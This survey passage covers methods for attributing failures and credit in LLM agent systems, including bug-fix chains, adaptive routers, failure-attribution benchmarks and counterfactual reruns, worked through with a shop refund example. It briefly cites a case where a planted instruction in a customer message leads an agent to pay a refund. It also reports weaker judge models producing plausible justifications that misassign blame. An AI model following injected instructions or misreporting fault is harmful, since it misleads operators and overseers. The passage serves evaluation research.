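The shop must also decide whether to revise old entries. A log that records each upgrade's effect when it shipped never needs revising, but its figures depend on the order in which the upgrades shipped. If the developers average over orders, the retriever's credit rises from 15 points in March to 19.5 in June, even though the retriever itself hasn't changed since March. Either policy works if readers know which one applies. The draft of the CFA Institute's *Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025) recommends that firms disclose how often they calculate attribution and whether they linked shorter periods together. It also says they should keep the method consistent and not choose dates that flatter the results. A team that starts its log just after a bad release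 could make every later upgrade look better than it was.

### Errors that later steps inherit

The retriever and model upgrades produce the same system in either order. In a long task, however, an agent's early work changes the conditions for its later work. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains of related fixes. It tested seven models under two main conditions. In one, each bug started from code that contained the human developers' fixes for all earlier bugs in the chain. In the other, the agent's own earlier changes stayed in the code. On average, the models fixed 58.9% of bugs when working from the developers' earlier fixes and 36.5% when working from their own.

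The results by position show where the loss arose. These figures cover the 97 chains that had exactly three bugs:

| Model and starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, correct earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, its own earlier fixes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correct earlier fixes | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, its own earlier fixes | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

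When given correct starting code, the agents fix the third bug more often than any other. A developer who saw only the runs with the agents' own fixes would conclude that they are bad at fixing it.

The results for complete chains also suggest that the damage came from earlier mistakes. If the fixes were independent, a 36.5% success rate per bug would mean that agents complete about 5% of three-bug chains. They completed 17.0% of all chains, close to the 20.0% they completed with correct starting code. Agents that fixed the early bugs properly seem to have done nearly as well on the later ones as they would have with human fixes. Multiplying average success rates worked for the retriever and the model, but here it would badly underestimate how often the whole task succeeds.

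Jin and colleagues use the term "chain error" for a later bug that an agent fixes when it starts from correct code but not when it starts from its own code. In the simplest harness, chain errors made up 318 of 663 failures (48%) on second and third bugs. Luck must explain some of them, but luck would also produce bugs that the agent fixes only when it starts from its own code, and the net success rate falls by about as much as the share of chain errors implies.

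When the researchers could trace a chain error to one shared file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In one case, the human developers had edited five files, while the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed because it relied on the other changes. Whether this was the agent's mistake depends on whether its fix is judged against the developers' changes or against the bug report, which didn't require the others. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests contain requirements that nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports, though they think this explains only a small portion of the failures.

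The effect of a harness can also depend on how far into a task developers measure it. When agents worked from their own earlier fixes, those that kept their full history solved 57.1% of first bugs, and those that summarised long histories solved 60.0%. By the third bug, these rates had fallen to 27.7% with the full history and 20.6% with summaries. Summarising would therefore look slightly better in a test with single bugs, even though keeping the full history works better over a chain of bugs. Carrying the conversation over from one bug to the next made almost no difference on average (36.9%), although it raised GPT-5.5's average from 42.2% to 46.8%.

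### Routers that learn from past traffic

An adaptive router adjusts its choices as results come in, so its current state depends on their order. In Armstrong's main experiment, a success moves the chosen option's weight 5% of the way towards 100%. A failure reduces the weight by 5% of its value and divides the amount removed among the other options. Suppose two models start with equal weights and the router happens to send 40 tasks in a row to Model A. Model A's weight ends at 29% if it solves the first 20 and fails the rest, but at 71% if it fails the first 20 and solves the rest.

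Giving recent results more influence makes sense if the provider changed Model A halfway through. But if the harder tasks happened to arrive later, the low weight is only a result of the task order.

Armstrong's method, BOHM (short for "Byproduct Of Hierarchical Metadata"), calculates each component's share by multiplying these weights along the path to it. The weights at each branching point add up to 1, so the shares of all components also add up to 1, and the shares within a group add up to the group's share. Developers can therefore use the same weights to find the share of a single model or a whole group.

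In the experiment with eighteen models, where the strongest six ended up with about two thirds of the weight, the router's only feedback was whether the model it chose for each problem had succeeded. The rank correlation between a model's share and its success rate averaged 0.74 for single runs, and rose to 0.93 when Armstrong first averaged the shares from 20 runs. A company's router has only one history, so 0.74 is the relevant figure. Grouping the models at random instead of by quality reduced that figure to 0.51.

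Even a router that works as designed can give weight to a component that lowers the overall score. According to Armstrong's long-run formula, if one model solves 80% of tasks and the other solves 60%, their weights settle at about two thirds and one third. The system then solves about 73% of tasks, and removing the weaker model would raise this to 80%.

Armstrong also compared learned shares with Shapley values in agents where one model chose among five others as tools. For each of 35 combinations of agent and benchmark, Armstrong replayed 100 recorded choices through an adaptive router to obtain the shares. To calculate the Shapley values, the researcher offered the agent all 31 possible menus of tools. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.80 to 1.00. It averaged 0.22 in the nine combinations where the agent's favourite tool was also the best one, and about 0.01 in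 the other 26. The results for GLM-5.1 on programming problems show how far the two can differ:

| Tool | Learned share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 4% | +0.19 |

GLM-5.1 sent 69% of requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, although gpt-oss-120b did better on the same problems. With only 100 problems, the small difference between those two tools' Shapley values could be due to chance. The contrast at the bottom of the table is more convincing, because Qwen3-Coder had the smallest share of requests but a clearly positive value, while two tools with much larger shares had negative values. A negative value means that making the tool available lowered success on average, presumably because GLM-5.1 then chose it over a better tool.

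Learning can also move credit from one component to another. If the shop improves Agent A's prompt, the router may learn from the better results and send Agent A more tasks the next month. A monthly Brinson analysis would count the second month's gain from those extra tasks as allocation, even though the prompt caused it. Leerink and van Breukelen describe the same problem in portfolios, using a fund and a benchmark that both start with half their money in each of two segments. The fund earns 12% in the first segment, where the benchmark earns 8%, and both lose 5% in the second. The first segment then makes up 54.1% of the fund and 53.2% of the benchmark. In the next period, the formulas count this gap as an allocation decision, although nobody made one. Leerink and van Breukelen report such effects separately as drift. The shop could similarly separate them by also testing the new prompt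 with the router's old weights frozen.

### When order should count

A useful test is whether a different order would have changed the end result. The fund ends at $132 and the upgraded system answers 72% of questions in either order. If the developers want to compare the two upgrades, the credit each one gets shouldn't depend on which was released first, so averaging over orders is better. They should leave out orders that could not have happened, just as they would leave out versions of the agent without an executor.

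Averaging over upgrade orders requires testing combinations that never shipped, which may be impossible if a provider has withdrawn the old model. The developers may then have only the release log, and they should describe its figures as the effects of the upgrades in the order they shipped.

For a chain of bug fixes, the order affects the result, and an average over orders would hide the cause. GPT-5.5 failed to fix 71.8% of third bugs when it worked from its own earlier changes, and 24.1% when it worked from correct code. The 47.7-point difference comes from the earlier steps, so a better method for fixing the third bug on its own would not remove it. An adaptive router falls between the two cases. If the shop upgrades a model after the router has learned to avoid it, the upgrade will have less effect than it would have had earlier, until enough new results have changed the weights.

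Some questions are about a particular order of upgrades, even when every order gives the same end result. If a manager asks what customers gained from the June release, the answer is 27 points, because the better retriever was already in place. If the developers are considering going back to the old retriever to save money, the relevant figure is the 24 points they would lose now. The 15 points recorded in March and the average of 19.5 would both understate that loss.

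## How well do records of a failed run show which part was at fault?

Jin and colleagues could separate inherited errors from new ones because they had agents fix each bug twice, once starting from correct code and once from code the agents had written. After a real failure, an investigator often has only the trace of the failed run. How much the investigator can learn from it depends partly on how "fault" is defined, and researchers define it in several ways.

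Suppose the online shop refunds damaged goods only within 30 days of delivery. A customer asks for a refund after 45 days, and the agent wrongly pays it. The trace has five steps:

| Step | Component | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retriever | Searched for the refund policy but returned the rules for gift cards |
| 2 | Retriever | Searched again and returned the right policy |
| 3 | Planner | Misread the limit as 60 days and planned a refund |
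| 4 | Verifier | Approved the plan, although its job is to check plans against the policy |
| 5 | Executor | Paid $120 |

The first visible mistake is the retriever's search at step 1. It did no harm, because the retriever found the right policy one step later.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, formally define the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the component at step *i* had acted correctly. The decisive step is then:

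i* = min { i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

Even with a better search at step 1, the planner would have misread the policy. If its plan at step 3 had been correct, the agent would have refused the refund. Correcting step 4 or 5 would also have prevented the payment, but step 3 comes first, so the planner made the decisive error.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third rule for TraceElephant, its benchmark of failed runs. The rule blames the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. If a later component is supposed to catch an error, the run counts as recoverable until that component misses it. After step 3, the verifier could still have rejected the plan, so this rule puts the fault at step 4, with the verifier. *AgentRx* (2026) similarly looks for the first failure from which the agent can't recover.

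Taken literally, this third rule would often pick a later step. A language model's choices vary, so the executor might have refused to pay even after the verifier approved the plan, and failure would not have been inevitable until step 5. In practice, applying the rule requires judging what each component was supposed to do.

Both the planner and the verifier are reasonable targets for a repair. If the planner misreads the policy in 5% of refund requests and the verifier misses one in five of those errors, the shop gets 1% of its refund decisions wrong. Halving either rate halves that figure. The trace of one failed run can't show which repair would be easier.

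Some failures have no decisive error under the formula. If the planner approves an ineligible refund and the executor sends it to the wrong customer, correcting either step alone still leaves a failure. In such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure the most, which requires a measure of partial failure.

The first visible mistake is the weakest of these definitions because successful runs contain mistakes too. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four leading models mark the first mistake in runs by programming agents. Models from different families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest models also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs.

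### Checking one stage at a time

If a system always works through the same stages, developers can check them in order and stop at the first one that fails. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes this approach for a large company's question-answering system. Experts labelled test questions with the right agents, documents and answers. The engineers checked the routing first, then retrieval for only the questions that had reached the right agents, and finally the answers. This way, they didn't blame a retriever for missing a document when the router had sent the question to the wrong collection. By studying the most important routing errors, the team raised the router's accuracy from around 70% to the high 80s.

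The resulting counts show where each run first went wrong, but not how much a repair would help. Suppose the router handles 80 of 100 questions correctly, the retriever finds the right documents for 60 of those 80, and the model answers 48 of those 60 correctly. If the later stages would do equally well on the questions that currently go astray, perfecting each stage would have these effects:

| Stage | Runs that first fail here | Extra correct answers from a perfect version |
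|---|---|---|
| Routing | 20 | 12 |
| Retrieval | 20 | 16 |
| Answering | 12 | 12 |

Routing and retrieval are blamed for the same number of failures, but perfecting retrieval would help more. Many of the misrouted questions would have failed at a later stage even if they had been routed correctly, and the check did not test how the later stages would have handled them.

Stage-by-stage checks also need a known correct output to compare against at every stage. Microsoft's engineers found this difficult for web searches, because links change and several pages can be equally good. An agent that can plan, act and replan any number of times may not have fixed stages to check.

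### Counting faults over many runs

Chowdhury and D'Souza's method, SETA, runs the system on an original input and on an altered version, such as a photograph with added fog, and checks whether each component behaves consistently. It therefore doesn't need correct outputs to compare against. For example, an object detector should not find new objects in the fog, and the objects it still finds should keep the same labels and nearly the same positions.

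SETA treats a test as a system failure if any component breaks one of these rules. The failure contribution of component *i* is:

FCᵢ = (failed tests in which component *i* breaks a rule) / (all failed tests)

Dividing each component's figure by the sum for all *m* components gives its share of the blame:

αᵢ = FCᵢ / (FC₁ + … + FCₘ)

Chowdhury and D'Souza tested the method on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects near the track and passes some of them to specialised classifiers, one of which reads speed limits. Only two of the five classifiers came into use during the test. These are some of the published scores:

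| Component | Impulse noise | Snow | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Main-signal classifier | 0.013 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The paper labels these scores α, but they can't be shares of the blame, because the columns don't add up to 1: the total is 0.10 for impulse noise and 1.05 for brightness. They make more sense as rates of inconsistent output. The detector had the highest score for all ten kinds of image corruption in the published table, so it's a sensible place to start looking.

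Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores measure correlation rather than cause, so the scores don't show that the detector caused the system's errors. Since any broken rule counts as a system failure, a component can get a high score for inconsistencies that never affect the final result. A component also gets a mark against it if the altered input changes whether it runs. For example, if fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the speed-sign classifier never runs and gets a mark for the detector's mistake.

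In another check, on an ensemble of three image classifiers, SETA's estimates came within 2 percentage points of each classifier's actual accuracy. But those classifiers work independently, so the check doesn't show whether SETA can trace an error that one component passes to another.

Software engineers have long used a related method called spectrum analysis, which compares the parts of a program that run in failed tests with those that run in successful ones. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted it to agents in a method called FAMAS. They run a failed task several more times, use a language model to turn each log into a list of agents, actions and results, and calculate how closely each action is associated with failure. One standard formula, Ochiai, works as follows. Let *F* be the number of failed runs, *f* the number of failed runs that contain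 the action, and *n* the number of all runs that contain it:

suspicion = f / √(F × n)

In one of their examples, agents had to find the volume of a fish bag given in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. They searched the web with a poor query and never recovered. A model that read the trace blamed an agent's later attempt to open a file, probably because the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found". Four more runs produced two failures and two successes. If the poor search appeared in all three failed runs and in neither successful one, its score is 3 / √(3 × 3) = 1. The agent that opens files acted only in the original run, so its score is 1 / √(3 × 1) = 0.58.

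FAMAS uses its own formula, which also accounts for how active each agent is. It correctly identified the action at fault in 29.35% of the failures in Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. It requires repeated runs and a way to tell which succeeded.

Repeating the same task rules out harder tasks as the reason some runs failed. But an action can also be common in failed runs because the failure caused it. If the shop's agent apologises to customers only after something has gone wrong, the apology gets a score of 1, even though removing it would not prevent the failure. To tell a cause from a consequence, developers have to change the action and run the system again.

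### Asking a model to read the trace

Many recent methods ask a language model to read the trace and name the faulty agent and step. Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts marked the decisive errors. Of these traces, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and have about nine steps on average. The other 58 come from a hand-designed system and are usually longer, and nine of them have more than 110 steps.

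Early results were poor. The table shows how often different methods found the exact step:

| Method | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole trace in one prompt | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| *AgenTracer*, a small trained model | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Liao and colleagues' method with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0% | 39.3% |
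| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The first four rows come from Liao and colleagues, and the last three from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The best models and methods of late 2026 find the marked step in about half of the short traces and a little over a third of the long ones. They name the right agent more often, which is easier because one agent may act many times in a run. Claude Opus 5 did so in 67% of short traces and 82% of long ones.

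The ranking of the newest models is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to 63 short and 28 long traces, so Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by a single trace on the long ones, where each result has a standard error of about 9 points.

Liao and colleagues made GPT-4o much better at locating faults by dividing the work into stages. Their method starts from the step where the failure became visible, traces the information behind it backwards, and then works forwards to find where the error entered and whether a later step corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same action without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and GPT-4o then judges, without rerunning the system, which repair would have made the run succeed.

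Training a model to find the fault also helps. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on failures that the researchers had either planted or analysed by replaying runs with corrections. On Who&When, this model beat much larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18%.

A model may also contain useful information that doesn't appear in its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to find the faulty step from the internal activity of small language models. For Qwen 7B, the probe found 47.6% of the faulty steps in short traces, while the best of three prompting methods found 14.3% with the same model. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on Who&When's labels and the prompted model was not.

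### What the trace leaves out

Who&When's traces record what each agent wrote, but not everything it received. Suppose the trace of the shop's failed refund shows only that the planner wrote "60 days". The planner may have misread the policy, or the retriever may have given it an old version that allowed 60 days. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, developers can't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

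They built TraceElephant to measure the effect of this missing information. It contains 220 failures from three agent systems, and each trace records the instructions, messages and tool results that every component received. A judge that could search the trace, and that knew the correct outcome of the task, named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record:

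| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No component inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No component inputs or description of the task and system | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% improvement in finding the faulty step between the first and last rows, which is a gain of 13 percentage points. Even with everything logged, the judge missed about seven in ten faulty steps. The comparison used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models would probably do better, but even a strong model can only guess at an input that nobody logged.

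Knowing the correct outcome also helped. Without it, accuracy fell to 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps. This matters for false passes, because a team that doesn't know the right answer may not know that the run failed.

Errors near the start of a run can be harder to find than later ones. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, the judge found 8% of the faulty steps in the first third of the trace, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible problems until much later, while a late error often leaves clear evidence, such as conflicting information. A developer who relies on such a judge could repair many late steps and overlook the planner.

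### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers can avoid relying on expert opinion by creating failures whose origin they know. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, made the agent commit an error there, and let it continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only the errors that turned success into failure. It contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error in text, image and video tasks.

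*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested several judges on 311 of these runs, in which an agent carries out household tasks in a text game. GPT-4.1 found the planted error in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

But a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step separately found the error in all 311 runs. Some of the errors are apparent only when steps are compared, which the classifier couldn't do. In one run, for example, the agent declares that a book is ready to be put away, although an earlier step records that the book isn't there. The classifier must therefore have picked up differences in wording between the planted errors and the other steps. In a second agent system with 3,276 runs, the same method found 95.2% of the errors.

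The planting procedure also left a cruder clue to the error's location, because in 310 of the 311 household runs the log contained the agent's reasoning up to the planted error and none after it. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these runs, and both found the error at least 99.7% of the time. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Prompted models' accuracy fell by at most 9 points, so their lower scores are better evidence of an ability to detect the error itself.

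Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with failures that arose naturally. Xu and Gao measured how often each method identified the first faulty turn:

| Method | 55 natural failures | 108 planted errors | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Linear probe of Qwen3-8B | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |

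The first two methods have the same overall score, but GPT-4.1 is far better on natural failures, the kind developers need to diagnose. The probe comes first only because two thirds of the errors are planted. Some of the difference may be due to the tasks, since all the coding failures are planted and most of the natural failures come from other agent tasks. On those agent tasks alone, the probe's advantage on planted errors shrinks from 46.9 points to 8.5, which could be due to chance.

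*AgenTracer* was trained partly on planted errors, but these results don't explain its success on Who&When. Who&When contains natural failures marked by experts, so clues left by the planting procedure would not have helped there.

### When experts name different steps

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single culprit. One expert may think that an agent should have searched the web before writing any code, while another considers either order acceptable. A benchmark that accepts only one step as the correct answer will therefore mark some reasonable answers wrong.

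MP-Bench is built from 289 failed runs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%.

MP-Bench therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them, and compares that ranking with one from several runs of a model. The score is 1 for a perfect match and gives most weight to the top-ranked steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer traces and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at attribution than they are.

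The experts disagreed, but they may not have disagreed about which error was decisive. Suppose all three mark step 3 of a trace, and the second also marks step 7 and the third step 9. They agree on only one of the three marked steps, yet they may all think step 3 decided the outcome. The experts also had no guidance on what should count as correct behaviour, because In and colleagues wanted to capture the experts' different views.

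A shared definition seems to produce more agreement. TraceElephant's experts followed Chen and colleagues' rule, and their first independent answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The figure for steps is slightly below the 0.667 that Krippendorff suggested as a minimum for even tentative conclusions. The experts then settled uncertain cases by discussion, so the final labels look more certain than the first answers were. *AgentRx* reports a higher agreement of 0.89 on a similar measure, for 170 failures. These results show that people can apply a definition fairly consistently, but not that the definition is right. The same experts might have agreed on different steps under another rule.

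Planted errors provide stronger evidence that at least some failures have an identifiable origin, but they don't settle which component should have stopped the error. If researchers planted the misreading in the shop's planner, the planner would be at fault under the decisive-error rule and the verifier under TraceElephant's. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in *Who&When Pro* have several acceptable answers. Some labels may also be wrong by chance, because an agent that succeeded once might have failed the second time even without the planted error. The benchmark would then label a harmless error as the cause.

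Single labels also don't fully explain the poor early scores. GPT-4o found about 16% of the marked steps in Who&When's short traces, while the newest models Zheng and colleagues tested found 43% to 52% in what appears to be half of the same traces. The labels were just as strict for the newer models, so most of the improvement probably came from the models.

When several repairs could have prevented a failure, a ranked list of possible causes is more useful than a single answer. Rankings were better when In and colleagues combined one answer from each of three different models than when they asked one model three times. On the longer traces, the best combination scored 0.50 and the best single model scored 0.44.

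### Failures that no agent caused

All these methods assume that some component was at fault, but the problem may lie in the task or the test. Suppose the shop shortened its refund period from 60 days to 30, but nobody updated the tests. An agent that correctly refuses a refund after 45 days now fails the test. The formula for the decisive error would still identify the refusal as a faulty step, because approving the refund would have passed the test.

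*Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes coding agents' own failures from those caused by defective tasks, such as ambiguous instructions, broken environments or tests that give different results at different times. Human experts agreed closely on which was which, with a kappa of 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's automated system, AutoTriage, gives a model the trace and a safe environment for running the code and tests. With GPT-5.2 Codex, its agreement with the experts reached 0.833. Deciding whether the agent or the task was at fault is easier than picking one step out of dozens, which may explain why these figures are much higher than those for finding steps.

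Weaker models tended to attribute too many failures to the task, producing plausible justifications for the agent's behavior instead of identifying its mistakes. A team that relied on such a model to judge failures would spend time fixing sound tests and leave real faults in the agent.

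## What does rerunning a system with one thing changed establish?

After reading a trace, an investigator can use a counterfactual rerun to test a hypothesis about what caused the failure. For example, the shop's agent wrongly paid a refund 45 days after delivery. The planner had misread the 30-day limit as 60 days at step 3, and the verifier had approved the plan at step 4. To test whether the misreading caused the payment, the developers restore everything as it was just before step 3, including the customer's account and the messages the agent had seen. They insert a correct plan, let the other components run as usual, and record whether the agent pays. They repeat this many times because a language model's choices vary.

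Developers also need to rerun the original plan from the same point. Suppose, as before, that the verifier misses one in five of the planner's errors. The agent would then refuse the refund in about 80 of 100 reruns, even with the misreading still in the plan. Developers who had changed something irrelevant, such as the wording of a greeting, would see those 80 refusals and might think the change had corrected the outcome. A correct plan raises refusals from 80 to 100, so its effect is 20 percentage points.

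*ReplayRCA* (2026) builds this comparison into its score. Let aₜ be the agent's original action at step *t* and a′ the replacement, and let Y be 1 if a rerun succeeds and 0 if it fails. The effect of the replacement is:

effect = average of Y(t, a′) − average of Y(t, aₜ)

Each average comes from five reruns. The second average is a placebo because its reruns are restored and continued in the same way but keep the original action.

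### Redrawing one step at a time

Shah's Causal Agent Replay offers five ways to change a run at a chosen step:

| Operation | What changes | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, but the same model decides again | The planner writes a new plan from the same messages |
| Action | The component's action | The investigator inserts a plan that refuses the refund |
| Observation | The result of a tool call | The order lookup returns a different delivery date |
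| Context | The history that the component sees | The investigator deletes a misleading message |
| Policy | The model, from this step onwards | A stronger model takes over |

Shah's attribution method resamples one step of a recorded run while keeping the earlier steps unchanged. It then lets the run continue and measures how much the share of bad outcomes falls. This doesn't require knowing what the right action would have been, unlike *AgenTracer*, which replaces actions with correct ones.

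The difficulty is that redrawing a step also redraws every step after it. With the same verifier, suppose that the planner misreads the policy 5% of the time and the executor always carries out an approved plan. Redrawing each step of the failed run would give these results:

| Step redrawn | Wrong refunds in the reruns | Fall from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retriever's first search | 1% | 99 points |
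| 2. Retriever's second search | 1% | 99 points |
| 3. Planner | 1% | 99 points |
| 4. Verifier | 20% | 80 points |
| 5. Executor | 100% | 0 points |

The first search did no harm, but redrawing it has as large an effect as redrawing the plan, because the planner then runs again too. Shah therefore looks for the "point of commitment", the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing a step after that point no longer turns the failure into a success.

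In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction, and the point of commitment is the agent's decision to pay, since nothing checks that decision. In the shop's failed run, the point of commitment is step 4, although the planner made the decisive error at step 3. The rule finds the last opportunity to avoid the failure, which may be a good place for a better check but isn't always where the error began.

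Resampling can also miss an error that a component makes every time. If the planner always misreads this policy, resampling step 3 produces the same bad plan, and the share of wrong refunds is 20%, the same as when only the verifier is resampled. Inserting a correct plan would reveal the error.

The answer can also change with the number of reruns. Suppose the executor refuses to carry out an approved plan 3% of the time. Twenty reruns would probably be too few to establish this, but 500 would include about 15 refusals, enough for the confidence interval to exclude zero. The point of commitment would then move from the verifier to the executor. Requiring a minimum effect size, such as 10 percentage points, would prevent that move.

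### A failure that needs two errors

Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Shah tested this with an artificial system, explaining a failed run in which both steps had gone wrong. The expected total effect was 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so both go wrong in 9% of runs.

If a system fails only when both of its steps err, and each step independently errs 30% of the time, rerunning one step after a failure while keeping the other's error lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%. Each step then seems responsible for 70 points, and the two effects add up to 140, although rerunning both steps removes only 91. If the investigator instead measures the effect of rerunning each step after the other has already been rerun, the chance of failure falls from 30% to 9%. Each step then gets 21 points, which leaves more than half of the total unexplained.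 As errors become rarer, the first method approaches 100 points for each step, counting the blame twice, and the second approaches zero, leaving all of it unassigned.

Shapley values, here calculated over steps instead of components, average the two results, so each step should get (70 + 21)/2 = 45.5 points. Shah's program, which sampled different orders, estimated 44 and 45 points, and about zero for a third step that had no effect. As with the planner and the verifier, the even split doesn't predict the effect of a repair, because redrawing either step alone would have given this run a 70% chance of avoiding failure.

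Shah validated both methods only on synthetic systems with a known cause. This was a sensible first test, because a method that fails there can't be trusted elsewhere. But those systems had only a few steps, and the test doesn't show how well the methods work on a language model's long, messy runs.

### How often repairs rescue failed runs

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reruns to test explanations proposed by a language model. The method divides a failed run into trials, each beginning when the agents make a new plan. For each trial, GPT-4o names a suspected step and writes a correction, either to the plan or to the lead agent's instructions to another agent. The system then resumes from that point three times.

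| Tasks | Trials corrected | Successful reruns | Hypotheses confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | | | |

A hypothesis counted as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the correction but made little progress. The remaining hypotheses were partly confirmed or inconclusive. In one refuted case, the model's hypothesis was that an agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. Many results were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. For example, one agent was told to jump to the end of an article but had no tool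 for scrolling that far. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the same method solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

Two comparison methods, which ask the system to criticise and revise its work at the end of a run, fixed none of 26 failed GAIA cases. This suggests that correcting a run partway through works better than revising its final answer, but it doesn't show how often the system would have succeeded if it had resumed from the same points without a correction.

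*MASIF* (2026) ran that control on the same kind of mathematics system and problems. Replaying failed runs without correction rescued 42.1% of them, and corrections gave no clear additional benefit. The two papers used different runs, so 42.1% can't be subtracted from DoVer's 49.0%, but it suggests that much of DoVer's success in mathematics came from trying again. Ma and colleagues' system had solved 91% of the problems at the first attempt, so many of its failures may have been bad luck. If each rerun had a 42.1% chance of success and the corrections did nothing, the two-out-of-three rule would still "confirm" about 38% of hypotheses.

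The web research and GAIA results in the first two rows are harder to explain by luck, because the system had originally solved only 5 of those 57 tasks. *MASIF* also found that corrections rescued substantially more runs than plain replay did in four of its seven configurations. Corrections can therefore help, but the benefit depends on the system and the task.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step of a single agent's failed run. A model proposes three small corrections to the step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

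This rule makes lucky rescues more likely. If a fresh attempt from any step would succeed 20% of the time, at least one of three attempts would succeed 49% of the time. With four steps to test, the chance of finding at least one "responsible" step would be 93%, even if none of the corrections helped.

Most of the repairs also didn't involve a full rerun. Only the programming tasks used execution to check the result. For the other three sets of tasks, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of the two web-based sets by hand and confirmed 90.9% and 86.2% of those they could judge. The published passes and failures for the programming tasks add up to 1,011, but the table lists only 947 tasks.

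The model that wrote the corrections could see the right answer but was told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the success rate of individual corrections from 62.6% to 41.4% on one set of web questions and from 64.7% to 58.7% on the other. It made little difference in mathematics and slightly improved the programming results. Some of the web corrections may therefore show that a step could have led to the right answer if the agent had already known it.

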